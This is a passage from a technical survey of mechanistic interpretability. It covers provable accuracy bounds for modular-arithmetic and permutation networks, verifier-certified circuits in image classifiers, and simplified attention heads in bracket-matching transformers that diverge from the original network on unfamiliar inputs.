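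$$\text{clock: } \cos(k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

The clock and pizza formulas both give the right answer the highest score, but under the pizza formula all the scores are close to zero for some pairs $a$ and $b$. The networks in this study had fixed attention and were supposed to follow the pizza formula. In the one that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, however, the clock formula fitted the scores better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. Each unit in that network also responds weakly to twice its main frequency, which raises the right answer's score for the pairs where the pizza formula gives almost nothing. Because the pizza formula omits this response, it would badly understate the right answer's lead over the others on a dataset made up of such pairs.

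Yip and colleagues also explained the middle layer, which earlier work had described only by running it on every input. The layer approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)),$$

with each unit contributing one rectangle under the curve. The actual error of this approximation is 3% to 5%. The error they could prove without trying all inputs is 48% to 70%, so worst-case reasoning is expensive here too. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* takes a different approach to related ReLU networks: this 2026 paper proves that idealised versions built from cosine and square waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy as their width grows. To apply that result to a trained network, someone would still have to bound its distance from the ideal one.

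*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that a simple ReLU network without added constants cannot do modular addition exactly for lists of two different lengths, unless the lengths differ by a multiple of the modulus. As in ARC's networks, multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't change the answer. If the input records how often each number occurs, a list of three 1s is a list of two 1s multiplied by 1.5, so the network must give both the same answer, although the correct answers are 3 and 2. A network proven exact at one length must therefore fail on some inputs at most other lengths. A sine network with two units and added constants can be exact at every length.

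*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) tested two published explanations of networks that combine permutations. Given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, a network should output the result of doing one after the other. One explanation is that the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. The other is that each unit responds the same way to every permutation in a family called a coset. Both describe real patterns in the weights, but neither fully explains how the units work together.

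Wu and colleagues found a more specific structure that explains both patterns. In many networks, the units correspond to pairs of vectors from a small set, and each permutation rearranges the vectors within that set. In an idealised network of this kind, the right answer wins by the same margin for every input, so one run is enough to check all 14,400 pairs. The trained network must also be right on any input where its distance from the idealised network is smaller than that margin.

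Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to prove an accuracy bound for each one. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% every time, because many different weights fit it and the bound has to hold for the worst of them. The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for about half. Computing it took roughly a third of the time of an exhaustive check. On inspection, many of the failed networks did not fully match the explanation. For example, some lacked some of the pairs of vectors.

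Ablation-style experiments had not revealed the problem. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that earlier researchers had used to support the coset explanation, this time on a network for which it could not be true, and the results again seemed to support it. A bound of 0% is also only weak evidence against the explanation, since a loose proof can produce it even when the explanation is partly right. Nor does it mean that the network makes mistakes. The exhaustive check gave an average accuracy of 100%, including the networks that nobody could explain.

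## Circuits certified for regions of inputs and for changes of dataset

Gross and colleagues could compare their proofs with an exhaustive check because their networks accept only about 17 million inputs. Nobody can try every possible photograph, so a certificate for an image classifier has to cover a limited region of inputs or guarantee something else. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) takes the first approach, certifying that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's for every image nearly identical to one of a few chosen images. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies that changing a few of the examples used in a search for a circuit doesn't change the result. Both papers offer provable robustness, but only the first certificate concerns what the network computes.

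### Agreement within small balls

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a stated region. A program called a verifier takes the network, the region and a description of the unwanted outputs. It either proves that no input in the region produces such an output, finds one that does, or runs out of time. Hadad and colleagues use a leading verifier called α,β-CROWN, which computes upper and lower bounds on the activations layer by layer, starting from the limits on the input. The bounds get looser at each ReLU unit that might switch between on and off within the region, because only units that stay on or stay off are linear there. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and bounds each one, which can lead to exponentially many cases. The problem is NP-hard,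 so some questions will always take too long.

For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues take three test images $x_1, x_2, x_3$ of the same class $k$, all of which the network classifies correctly. They require that

$$|f_C(z)_k - f_G(z)_k| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of some } x_j,$$

where $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ is the circuit with everything outside it set to zero, and the subscript $k$ picks out the score for class $k$. "Within $\epsilon$" means that no pixel differs by more than $\epsilon$. The set of such images is called a ball, although it is really a cube with one dimension per pixel.

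Verifiers normally check a condition on one network, but this condition involves two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network to a copy of itself in which everything outside the circuit is fixed at zero. Both halves receive the same image, and the joined network outputs both lists of scores, so the verifier can bound the difference directly. Bounding each score separately can overstate the difference. If both scores range from 3 to 9 over the ball, separate bounds would allow a gap of 6, even if the two scores always rise and fall together.

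The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components from the last layer to the first, deleting a component only if the verifier proves that the condition still holds without it. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with an ordinary test that checks the tolerance only on the three images. They then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuits met the condition over the whole balls.

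| Images | Components | Radius $\epsilon$ | Tolerance $\delta$ | Size, ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that pass | Size, certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
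| TaxiNet (runway views) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

(Sizes and times are averages over at least 100 circuits. The MNIST layers have 13, 11 and 10 neurons, which makes 34, although the paper also gives the total as 31.)

The ordinary searches took less than a third of a second, and most of their circuits failed. Agreement on three images therefore seems to be poor evidence of agreement on images that look the same to a person. The certified circuits all pass by construction, and the ordinary search was a weak baseline because it never tested nearby images. A search that also tested some adversarial changes to the three images might have closed much of the gap in a fraction of the time, though without a proof.

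The tolerance applies only to the score of the correct class, so the circuit may choose a different class from the network if another score rises. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the winning class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up. This was easier to meet. Certified circuits needed only 12.0 neurons on average, and 73% of the ordinary circuits passed.

### Where the balls end

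If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as they usually do, a radius of 0.01 lets each pixel change by up to two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The radius for traffic signs is smaller than one step, so each of those balls contains only one image that such a file could store. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel turns some pixels from nearly black to nearly white, which puts the image far outside the ball. Almost any new image from the training distribution is also outside. The certificate therefore covers a much smaller set of images than the set of ordinary test images, and it does not cover photographs in a new style.

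Circuits can be certified for larger balls, but they become less useful as explanations because they include more of the network. On MNIST, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 28.8 at 0.05, which is most of the network. None of the ordinary circuits passed at 0.05.

In principle, though, a verifier can check a region that contains no training data. In the two-unit network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, tests on the training inputs could not reveal the second unit. A verifier checking whether the first unit alone matches the network from 0 to 20, with a tolerance of 2, would return a counterexample, because the gap exceeds 2 once $x$ passes 10.002. This requires that the chosen region include inputs where the gap exceeds the tolerance, and that the verifier finish running.

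### Replacing activations outside the circuit

Setting everything outside the circuit to zero is questionable, because a component may rarely or never output zero in normal use. In the second guarantee of Hadad and colleagues, the components outside the circuit instead take the activations they would have on some other image $z$, while the circuit processes a fixed image $x_j$. The circuit's score must stay within $\delta$ of the full network's score on $x_j$ for every $z$ in a ball around $x_j$. To check this, Hadad and colleagues again join two copies. One processes $z$ and passes its activations outside the circuit to the other, which processes $x_j$.

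Circuits found with zeros or average activations passed this check between 33% and 63% of the time, depending on the dataset. Hadad and colleagues left out of these percentages the 31% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the verifier could not decide whether the circuit passed. The certified circuits were similar in size to the others and kept about 66 of the 72 filters on CIFAR-10. Finding a certified circuit took an hour and a half on average.

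This guarantee covers many substitute values, but they all come from images very close to $x_j$. Researchers who study language models often substitute activity from a different prompt, which is a much larger change.

Requiring both guarantees together also helps the search for a minimal circuit. Normally, a search that deletes one component at a time can get stuck. In a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$, deleting any one of the three terms changes the output, so the search keeps all three, even though $x$ alone gives the same output. Hadad and colleagues prove that if the substitute activations come from a region at least as large as the input region, and can be combined freely, adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. The search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without making it invalid.

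### Deleting examples and counting votes

Anani and colleagues start from the weakness that Rai and colleagues found in language models, where choosing different examples often gives a different circuit. For example, to find the circuit for "African crocodile", a typical method scores every component on 50 crocodile photographs and keeps the highest-scoring fraction in each layer. It may keep a component because several of the photographs happen to include a bird.

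Their remedy treats the search method as a black box and runs it many times.

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p$, and search for a circuit using whatever remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is selected.
3. Include a component if its selection rate is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if its rejection rate is. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

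The certificate states how many edits to the dataset the decisions can withstand, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Suppose that two datasets differ by $r$ edits. With probability at least $p^r$, a run deletes every example affected by the edits, and the search then sees the same data in both cases. A component's true selection rate can therefore differ by at most $1 - p^r$ between the two datasets. If it was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$. Solving for $r$ gives

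$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, this is $\log 0.55 / \log 0.9 \approx 5.67$, which rounds down to 5 edits. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because the selection rates are estimated from a finite number of runs.

Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged by any $r$ edits, but this goes further than their proof. The proof shows that a component selected in most runs will still be selected in most runs, but not that its selection rate will stay above $\tau$. For example, a search method might always select a certain neuron unless the dataset contains one particular picture. Without the picture, the selection rate is 100%. If someone adds it and $p = 0.6$, the picture is deleted in 60% of runs, so the selection rate drops to 60%. The procedure then abstains, and the neuron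 leaves the circuit after a single edit. The proof does guarantee that no certified component can switch from included to excluded, or vice versa, within $r$ edits.

A large radius requires a high deletion probability, and therefore a lot of data. With 50 images and $p = 0.9$, a run keeps five images on average. For their main ImageNet experiments, Anani and colleagues chose $p = 0.6$, which gives a radius of one edit. With 1,000 images per class, they could reach a radius of 59 and still outperform ordinary circuits.

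Even a large radius would not protect against a misleading cue that all the examples share. If every crocodile in the dataset is lying on a riverbank, components that respond to riverbanks will win nearly every vote, and replacing a few photographs will not change that. The circuit would then correctly be certified as stable. Testing it on crocodiles in open water corresponds to replacing the whole dataset, and the theorem does not guarantee how the circuit will perform on any image, whether or not it is in the dataset.

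### Better results on shifted images

In experiments, the certified circuits nevertheless did much better than ordinary circuits on shifted images. Anani and colleagues found circuits in the network ResNet-101 for 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then tested the same circuits on four other collections. Accuracy is the share of images of a class that the circuit for that class labels correctly, averaged over classes. Size is the fraction of components that the circuit keeps.

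| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses, settings and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet-C (blurred images) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
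| ImageNet-O (objects outside the ImageNet classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The paper's headline 56% relative improvement is the rise from 60% to 94% on ImageNet-A. Pictures of what individual neurons respond to suggest a reason. In the circuit for digital watches, the components on which the procedure abstained responded mostly to hands and wrists, while the certified ones responded to watch faces and dials. Averaging over many runs only partly explains the improvement, since including every component selected in more than half of the same 1,000 runs gave lower accuracy than the 95% threshold did.

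However, these figures are a poor measure of whether the circuit describes the network. On ImageNet-A the full network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuit 94%, so on average the two must disagree on at least 87% of the images. A faithful description would have reproduced the network's mistakes. A circuit can also score well by being biased towards the class being tested, since one that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Anani and colleagues report that accuracy falls when circuits get large, because they then include components that favour competing classes. Removing those components may account for some of the gain, and a test on images of other classes would show how much. The circuit sizes in the table are also the ones that gave the best accuracy on each test collection, and the ImageNet test used the same photographs as the search for circuits.

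The gains also depend on the search method and the network. With two other ways of scoring components, certified circuits reached only 36% and 28% accuracy on ImageNet-A, against 20% and 24% for ordinary circuits. On a vision transformer, the best certified and ordinary circuits differed by no more than about two percentage points.

Anani and colleagues also repeated the search on the shifted images to see whether it would find the same components. The certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet versions than ordinary circuits did with theirs, except on ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely between classes for both kinds of circuit. The objects in ImageNet-O belong to none of the ImageNet classes, so there may be no common concept for the two searches to find. For the same reason, the 98% accuracy on ImageNet-O is hard to interpret as success.

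For language, Anani and colleagues tested the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on tasks that included naming the person who receives an object in a short story and continuing a range of years. On familiar prompts, the ordinary and certified circuits were all 100% accurate, and the certified ones used 38% to 75% fewer connections. For the shifted prompts, they added distracting clauses. With these prompts, the certified circuit for a hard version of the naming task scored 91%, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit and 79% for the full model, but it used almost as many connections as the ordinary circuit. On the other two tasks, the certified circuits scored 100% with 40% and 80% fewer connections.

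The certified radii for GPT-2 range from 8 to 59 edits, but the largest ones look doubtful. Each search dataset has 100 prompts, and the radii above 40 use a deletion probability of 0.99. Runs therefore keep one prompt on average, and about 37% of them ($0.99^{100}$) keep none. Since only about 63% of runs keep any prompts, a component selected in 85% of runs must also be selected in some of the empty ones. If the software returns a default circuit when no prompts remain, every certified component must belong to that default. If it avoids empty runs instead, the formula overstates the radius.

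### How far verification scales

The procedure of Anani and colleagues certified a circuit in 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary search. It is this fast because it computes each image's scores once and reuses them, and because it never has to bound the network's output. Certificates like those of Hadad and colleagues do require such bounds, and the computation they need grows quickly. On CIFAR-10, certifying a circuit this way took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, the 3,840 components that Anani and colleagues considered in ResNet-101 would take 44 hours for a single circuit, and each check would be much harder on so large a network.

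Parameter counts alone can make verification look more advanced than it is. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test problems for networks with up to 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for the largest network vary only one pixel. The problem set for vision transformers uses networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Its designers deliberately made these networks small and replaced layer normalization with something easier to verify. In these problems, each pixel can change by one step of brightness. α,β-CROWN won the competition again, and an AI coding tool wrote the second-place verifier in two months under human direction, so progress may speed up. For now, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), circuit certificates based on proofs or verifiers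 work only on small models.

Language models are especially hard to verify because attention multiplies activations by each other, which makes the formulas non-linear. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, could verify circuits directly in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, but had to rebuild the part to be verified in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani removed the model's normalization, replaced the learned attention patterns of two heads with short programs, and retrained only the weights attached to those heads. One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary in the circuit. A solver then proved in 67 seconds that a circuit with three connections gives the right answer on 1,280 listed prompts. Running the circuit on those prompts would have established the same result. The solver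 also proved that each answer stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in the final activations.

The proof applies to the rebuilt circuit, but the model can also do the task another way. When Somani switched off the same two heads before installing the programs, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. Circuits found by ordinary search were also unreliable on new prompts. A circuit for closing brackets got all 256 of the prompts used to find it right, but only 247 of 256 new ones. After two more rounds with more data, the search found a bracket circuit that made no mistakes on 512 new prompts, but that circuit included all 144 of the model's attention heads. Somani makes no claim about the verified quotation-mark circuit beyond its 1,280 prompts, and reports a counterexample from outside them.

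## Simplified copies of a bracket-matching transformer

Closing brackets in the right order takes little more than counting, so people can design a transformer for the task by hand and compare trained networks with it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task and then simplified one part of each network. They tested whether each simplified copy still agreed with the original on unfamiliar inputs.

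### Brackets and nesting depth

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and no two pairs cross. For example, `([]{})` is balanced and `([)]` is not. The balanced strings with a given set of bracket types form a Dyck language. The nesting depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.

| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `}` | `)` |
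|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The next closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After `([]{}`, the depth is 1 and the most recent opening bracket at that depth is `(`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

The hand-designed transformer does this in two layers. Its first attention head attends equally to the $t$ tokens so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. This gives the depth divided by $t$, which is $(3-2)/5$ after `([]{}`. The rest of the layer turns this number into a representation of the depth. The second head finds the most recent opening bracket at the same depth, which gives the type of the next closing bracket.

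Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and depths of up to 10. The trained networks seem to work much like the hand-made design, although their first layer also passes on each bracket's type and position, which counting does not require. The researchers measured how often a network chose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. The networks were always right on strings whose structure (the pattern of opening and closing brackets, ignoring type) had appeared in training. They were almost always right on new structures, and about 75% accurate on strings with depths of up to 20.

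### Three ways to simplify an attention head

The simplifications change only the second head, which finds the matching bracket. This head computes a list of 32 numbers called a query, $q$, for the current token, and another called a key, $k$, for each token it can attend to. The larger the dot product $q \cdot k$, the more attention the head gives that token. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways.

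1. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition to find the $r$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_r$ that account for most of their size. The copy ignores all other directions, so it replaces $q \cdot k$ with $\sum_{i=1}^{r} (q \cdot v_i)(k \cdot v_i)$.
2. They sorted the keys and the queries into clusters. The copy replaces each key or query with the centre of the nearest cluster.
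3. They gave all the attention to the token with the highest score. This change needs no data.

The rest of the network stays the same, so anyone can run the copy on any string and check whether it makes the same prediction as the original.

This tests an assumption behind the common practice of interpreting attention heads by plotting keys and queries along two or three main directions and looking for a pattern. In these networks, such a plot shows the brackets arranged by depth, and a researcher could reasonably conclude that the head matches depths. This conclusion assumes that the directions missing from the plot do not matter, and a copy without those directions shows whether they do.

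### Copies that do worse than the network, and one that does better

On familiar structures, a copy with four of the 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new structures it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. The clustered copies showed the same pattern. Someone who relied on either kind of copy would have expected mistakes that the original did not make.

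New structures are common even within the training distribution. A string of 32 brackets can have about 35 million structures, so two random strings of that length almost never share one. Friedman and colleagues also tested a fresh sample from the training distribution. Nearly all its structures were new, and the results were almost the same as on long strings with new structures. The familiar test set is unusual because none of its strings is longer than 30 tokens. The four-dimensional copy therefore fails even on ordinary strings from the training distribution, and its near-perfect score applies only to short, common patterns. Only the strings nested more than ten deep are impossible under the training distribution.

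On those deeper strings, a copy with eight dimensions did worse than the original at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The copy with all its attention on one token was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeper strings, although it had matched the original closely on every other test set, including the new structures.

Friedman and colleagues trace much of this improvement to cases where the original gives the right bracket more attention than any other bracket but still gives too much to the rest. Suppose the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and two brackets of another type get 30% each. The wrong type then gets 60%, so the original may predict it. The copy gives the right bracket 100%, so it avoids the mistake. A researcher who used this copy to predict how the original handles deep nesting would overestimate its accuracy.

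### What the low-dimensional copies miss

On short strings with new structures, the low-dimensional copies tended to attend to a bracket too early in the string, at a depth that was wrong by an even number. They still distinguished odd depths from even ones but lost some finer distinctions, such as between 4 and 6. Knowing whether a depth is odd or even narrows the search for a bracket's partner a good deal, because there is always an even number of brackets between the two. One of the main directions in the keys and queries carries this information.

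At depths seen in training, the original network sometimes makes the same mistake as its eight-dimensional copy, attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. The copy therefore helps to explain why the network fails at those depths. Beyond depth 10, the two make different errors.

A direction that hardly matters on one set of strings can be decisive on another. Suppose the first four terms of the sum above usually favour the right bracket over the others by about 10, and the fifth term adds or subtracts about 1. Dropping the fifth term then changes almost nothing. But if the first four terms favour two brackets equally, the fifth decides between them. On a set of strings with many such ties, the model's predictions would depend heavily on a direction that accounts for very little of the variance in the training data.

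*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes direct evidence that variance is a poor guide to importance. A network learned to classify inputs by two features, one easy and one hard, and was always right about both on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the network used both in the same way. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the difference, which suggests that part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first. A researcher who kept only the directions with the most variance could lose the hard feature completely.

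Neuroscientists have had a similar problem. Friedman and colleagues point out that early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids, but some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Experiments with bars alone could not have revealed what those neurons do.

### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. These had four layers with four attention heads each and learned from about 200,000 Java functions. The researchers reduced the keys and queries of one head at a time and counted how often the copy agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly.

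The copies agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks were not trained on. The difference was largest for closing brackets and for words that had already occurred in the same function. It was smaller for spaces and for Java's reserved words, perhaps because the nearby text is usually enough to predict those. Agreement did not clearly differ between ordinary Java functions and more deeply nested ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other clues in the context also indicate which bracket comes next.

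One head stood out because reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. The head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Copying a word in an unfamiliar language seems to depend more on the directions that the simplification removed.

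In a further experiment, on translating short instructions into commands, the copies' faithfulness depended on the kind of shift. They were as faithful as usual when a known verb appeared in new combinations, but slightly less faithful on longer sequences. These experiments simplified only one head at a time, and Friedman and colleagues think that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger errors.

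### Several circuits that fit equally well

Each copy so far has come from a fixed recipe. Searching for a circuit raises another problem, because several circuits may match the network equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an exhaustive search of toy networks in which many circuits passed the usual tests. The search also found several acceptable accounts of what a circuit computes, and several ways to match the same algorithm to the network's activations.

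A 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the fourth of which is *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, describes an attempt to choose between such circuits. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many subcircuits gave the right answer on all four standard inputs, and the researchers tried to decide between two leading candidates, numbers 34 and 44.

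They first tested the candidates beyond the four standard inputs, by adding noise and by using much larger values, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1). Neither test clearly separated the candidates. The researchers had trained this network on noisy inputs, so it had learned roughly the right answers between and around the four standard inputs. When they trained another network with almost no noise, its leading subcircuits behaved very differently away from the standard inputs. Subcircuit 44 held up better under noise, but subcircuit 47 did better on distant inputs.

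The researchers then returned to the first network and changed its activations directly. When they changed neurons inside the circuit within their normal range, the results slightly favoured number 34. Extreme values in those neurons did not help distinguish the candidates, probably because the neurons' outputs level off and most circuits then look alike. Changing neurons outside the circuit made little difference within the normal range, but with extreme values neither candidate matched the network.

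The most decisive test took the activations inside the circuit from one input and the rest from another. It measured how much the answer depended on the neurons that a circuit leaves out, and number 34 scored clearly best. But several versions of number 34 use the same neurons with different connections, and they all received the same score. In a network with only four hidden neurons, all these tests together determined which neurons belong in the circuit but not which connections do.

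Language models have room for far more alternative circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify who receives an object in a short story, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each performed the task with 100% accuracy. The circuits shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random selections of that size would. Removing either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, although more than 90% of the other circuit was still in place. Each circuit could therefore be taken for the explanation of the behaviour, because it is enough by itself and the model fails without it.

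But circuits with different connections can still behave alike. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one task, copying a token that had followed the same text earlier in the prompt, using tokens from common or rare parts of the vocabulary. The circuits' connections varied with the tokens, but circuits found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also built small transformers that used two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

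Their result covers a mild shift, in which the tokens changed but the task did not. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found by varying seven reasonable choices in the analysis were not functionally interchangeable. Whole networks can also differ in this way. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that 270 separately trained bracket classifiers fell into groups that follow different rules on unfamiliar strings.

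The way researchers run a circuit can also hide such differences. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, not just the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Wider data and better simplifications

Friedman and colleagues accept that the copies may have failed partly because they were fitted to the wrong data. If the researchers had included deeper strings when they chose the clusters, some clusters could have represented the new depths.

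Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tried this kind of remedy on language models. They worked partly with transcoders, which approximate one of the small networks between a transformer's attention steps by adding up a few directions from a learned dictionary. Their method adjusts the dictionary using about 2,000 activations from the new kind of text, without labels or further training. This takes less than three seconds on the two models in the table below. The table shows how much the language model's prediction error changes when the transcoder's output replaces the real activations, so lower is better.

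| Model | New text | Original dictionary | Adjusted dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Recent web pages | 0.0281 | 0.0167 |
| GPT-2 small | Financial filings | 0.0201 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2 small | Prompts that induce hallucinations | 0.0473 | 0.0014 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Recent web pages | 0.0278 | 0.0269 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Financial filings | 0.0300 | 0.0230 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Prompts that induce hallucinations | 0.0354 | 0.0276 |

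In GPT-2, the adjustment nearly eliminated the error on two of the three kinds of text. The improvement was much smaller in Pythia, which has about ten times as many parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, where Lim and colleagues adjusted a related kind of dictionary, the error fell only from 0.0652 to 0.0602.

Choosing directions by variance was still risky with the new data. Lim and colleagues prove that the further the dictionary's main directions are from those of the new activations, the more of those activations the dictionary must miss. But when they only rotated GPT-2's dictionary onto the new main directions, one measure of how strongly its top features affect the model's output fell from 0.74 to 0.44. When they also refitted the individual directions, the measure rose to 0.96.

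Lampinen and colleagues doubt that experiments on a network's internals would solve this problem on their own, because researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose what to change. Such an experiment can confirm that a feature matters, but it can't reveal the features the tools missed. Keeping every weak direction wouldn't solve the problem either, because many are noise. They mainly recommend characterising the network's behaviour as completely as possible, over a wide range of conditions, and looking for every internal feature that contributes to it.

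A wider range of data would not have changed the copy that puts all its attention on one token, because that copy uses no data. Testing it on deeper strings did reveal its error, and the short programs that researchers extract from bracket transformers need a similar check on longer strings. Widening the data and testing the copy both require examples of the new inputs, or at least a good idea of what they will be like. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists the fidelity of simplified copies among the field's open problems.

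It may be possible to make predictions about the bracket networks without examples. When Friedman and colleagues plotted the keys and queries for deeper strings, the new depths continued the existing pattern but lay closer together, which may be why the network confuses them. The researchers could not predict these positions beforehand because they had studied the second head without working out exactly how the first layer computes the depth that head receives.

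## 270 bracket classifiers that agree in training and differ outside it

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Victoria Li, Jenny Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings, using training data that at least two different rules classify perfectly. They looked for internal patterns on ordinary inputs that would predict which rule each network follows on unfamiliar strings that the rules classify differently.

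### Two rules that fit the same training data

Each network reads a string of round brackets and answers true or false. Half of the training strings are properly nested and labelled true. The other half have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and are labelled false. A network can get every training string right by checking only that the two numbers are equal, or by checking for proper nesting, which also requires that the depth never falls below zero. The two rules give different answers for `())(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

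| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has two opening and two closing brackets, so the equal-count rule accepts it. The third bracket closes a bracket that was never opened, so the nesting rule rejects it. Li and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 strings of this kind. These strings resemble the training strings and are no longer than them, but they have probability zero under the training distribution, so the transfer bound gives no guarantee about them. The training data doesn't determine which rule is correct. By convention, Li and colleagues count a rejection as correct, so a network's nesting accuracy is the share of the 1,000 strings that it rejects.

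The networks have one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, and were trained with one of three strengths of weight decay, including zero. For each of the 18 combinations, the researchers trained 15 networks with different starting weights and orders of the training data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings from the training distribution, but they differed widely outside it.

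| Behaviour on the test strings | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every string (equal-count rule) | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| Accepts strings that start with `(` | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects at least 90% (close to the nesting rule) | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Anything else | 11 | 75 | 72 |

Li and colleagues describe three groups of networks, one for each of the first three rows, but the grouping is rough, as the last row shows. Most two-layer networks tend towards nesting without following it strictly, and three-layer networks vary widely. Only three of the 270 rejected every test string. Chance also had a large effect, since changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data sometimes changed nesting accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

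### A leftover check on the first bracket

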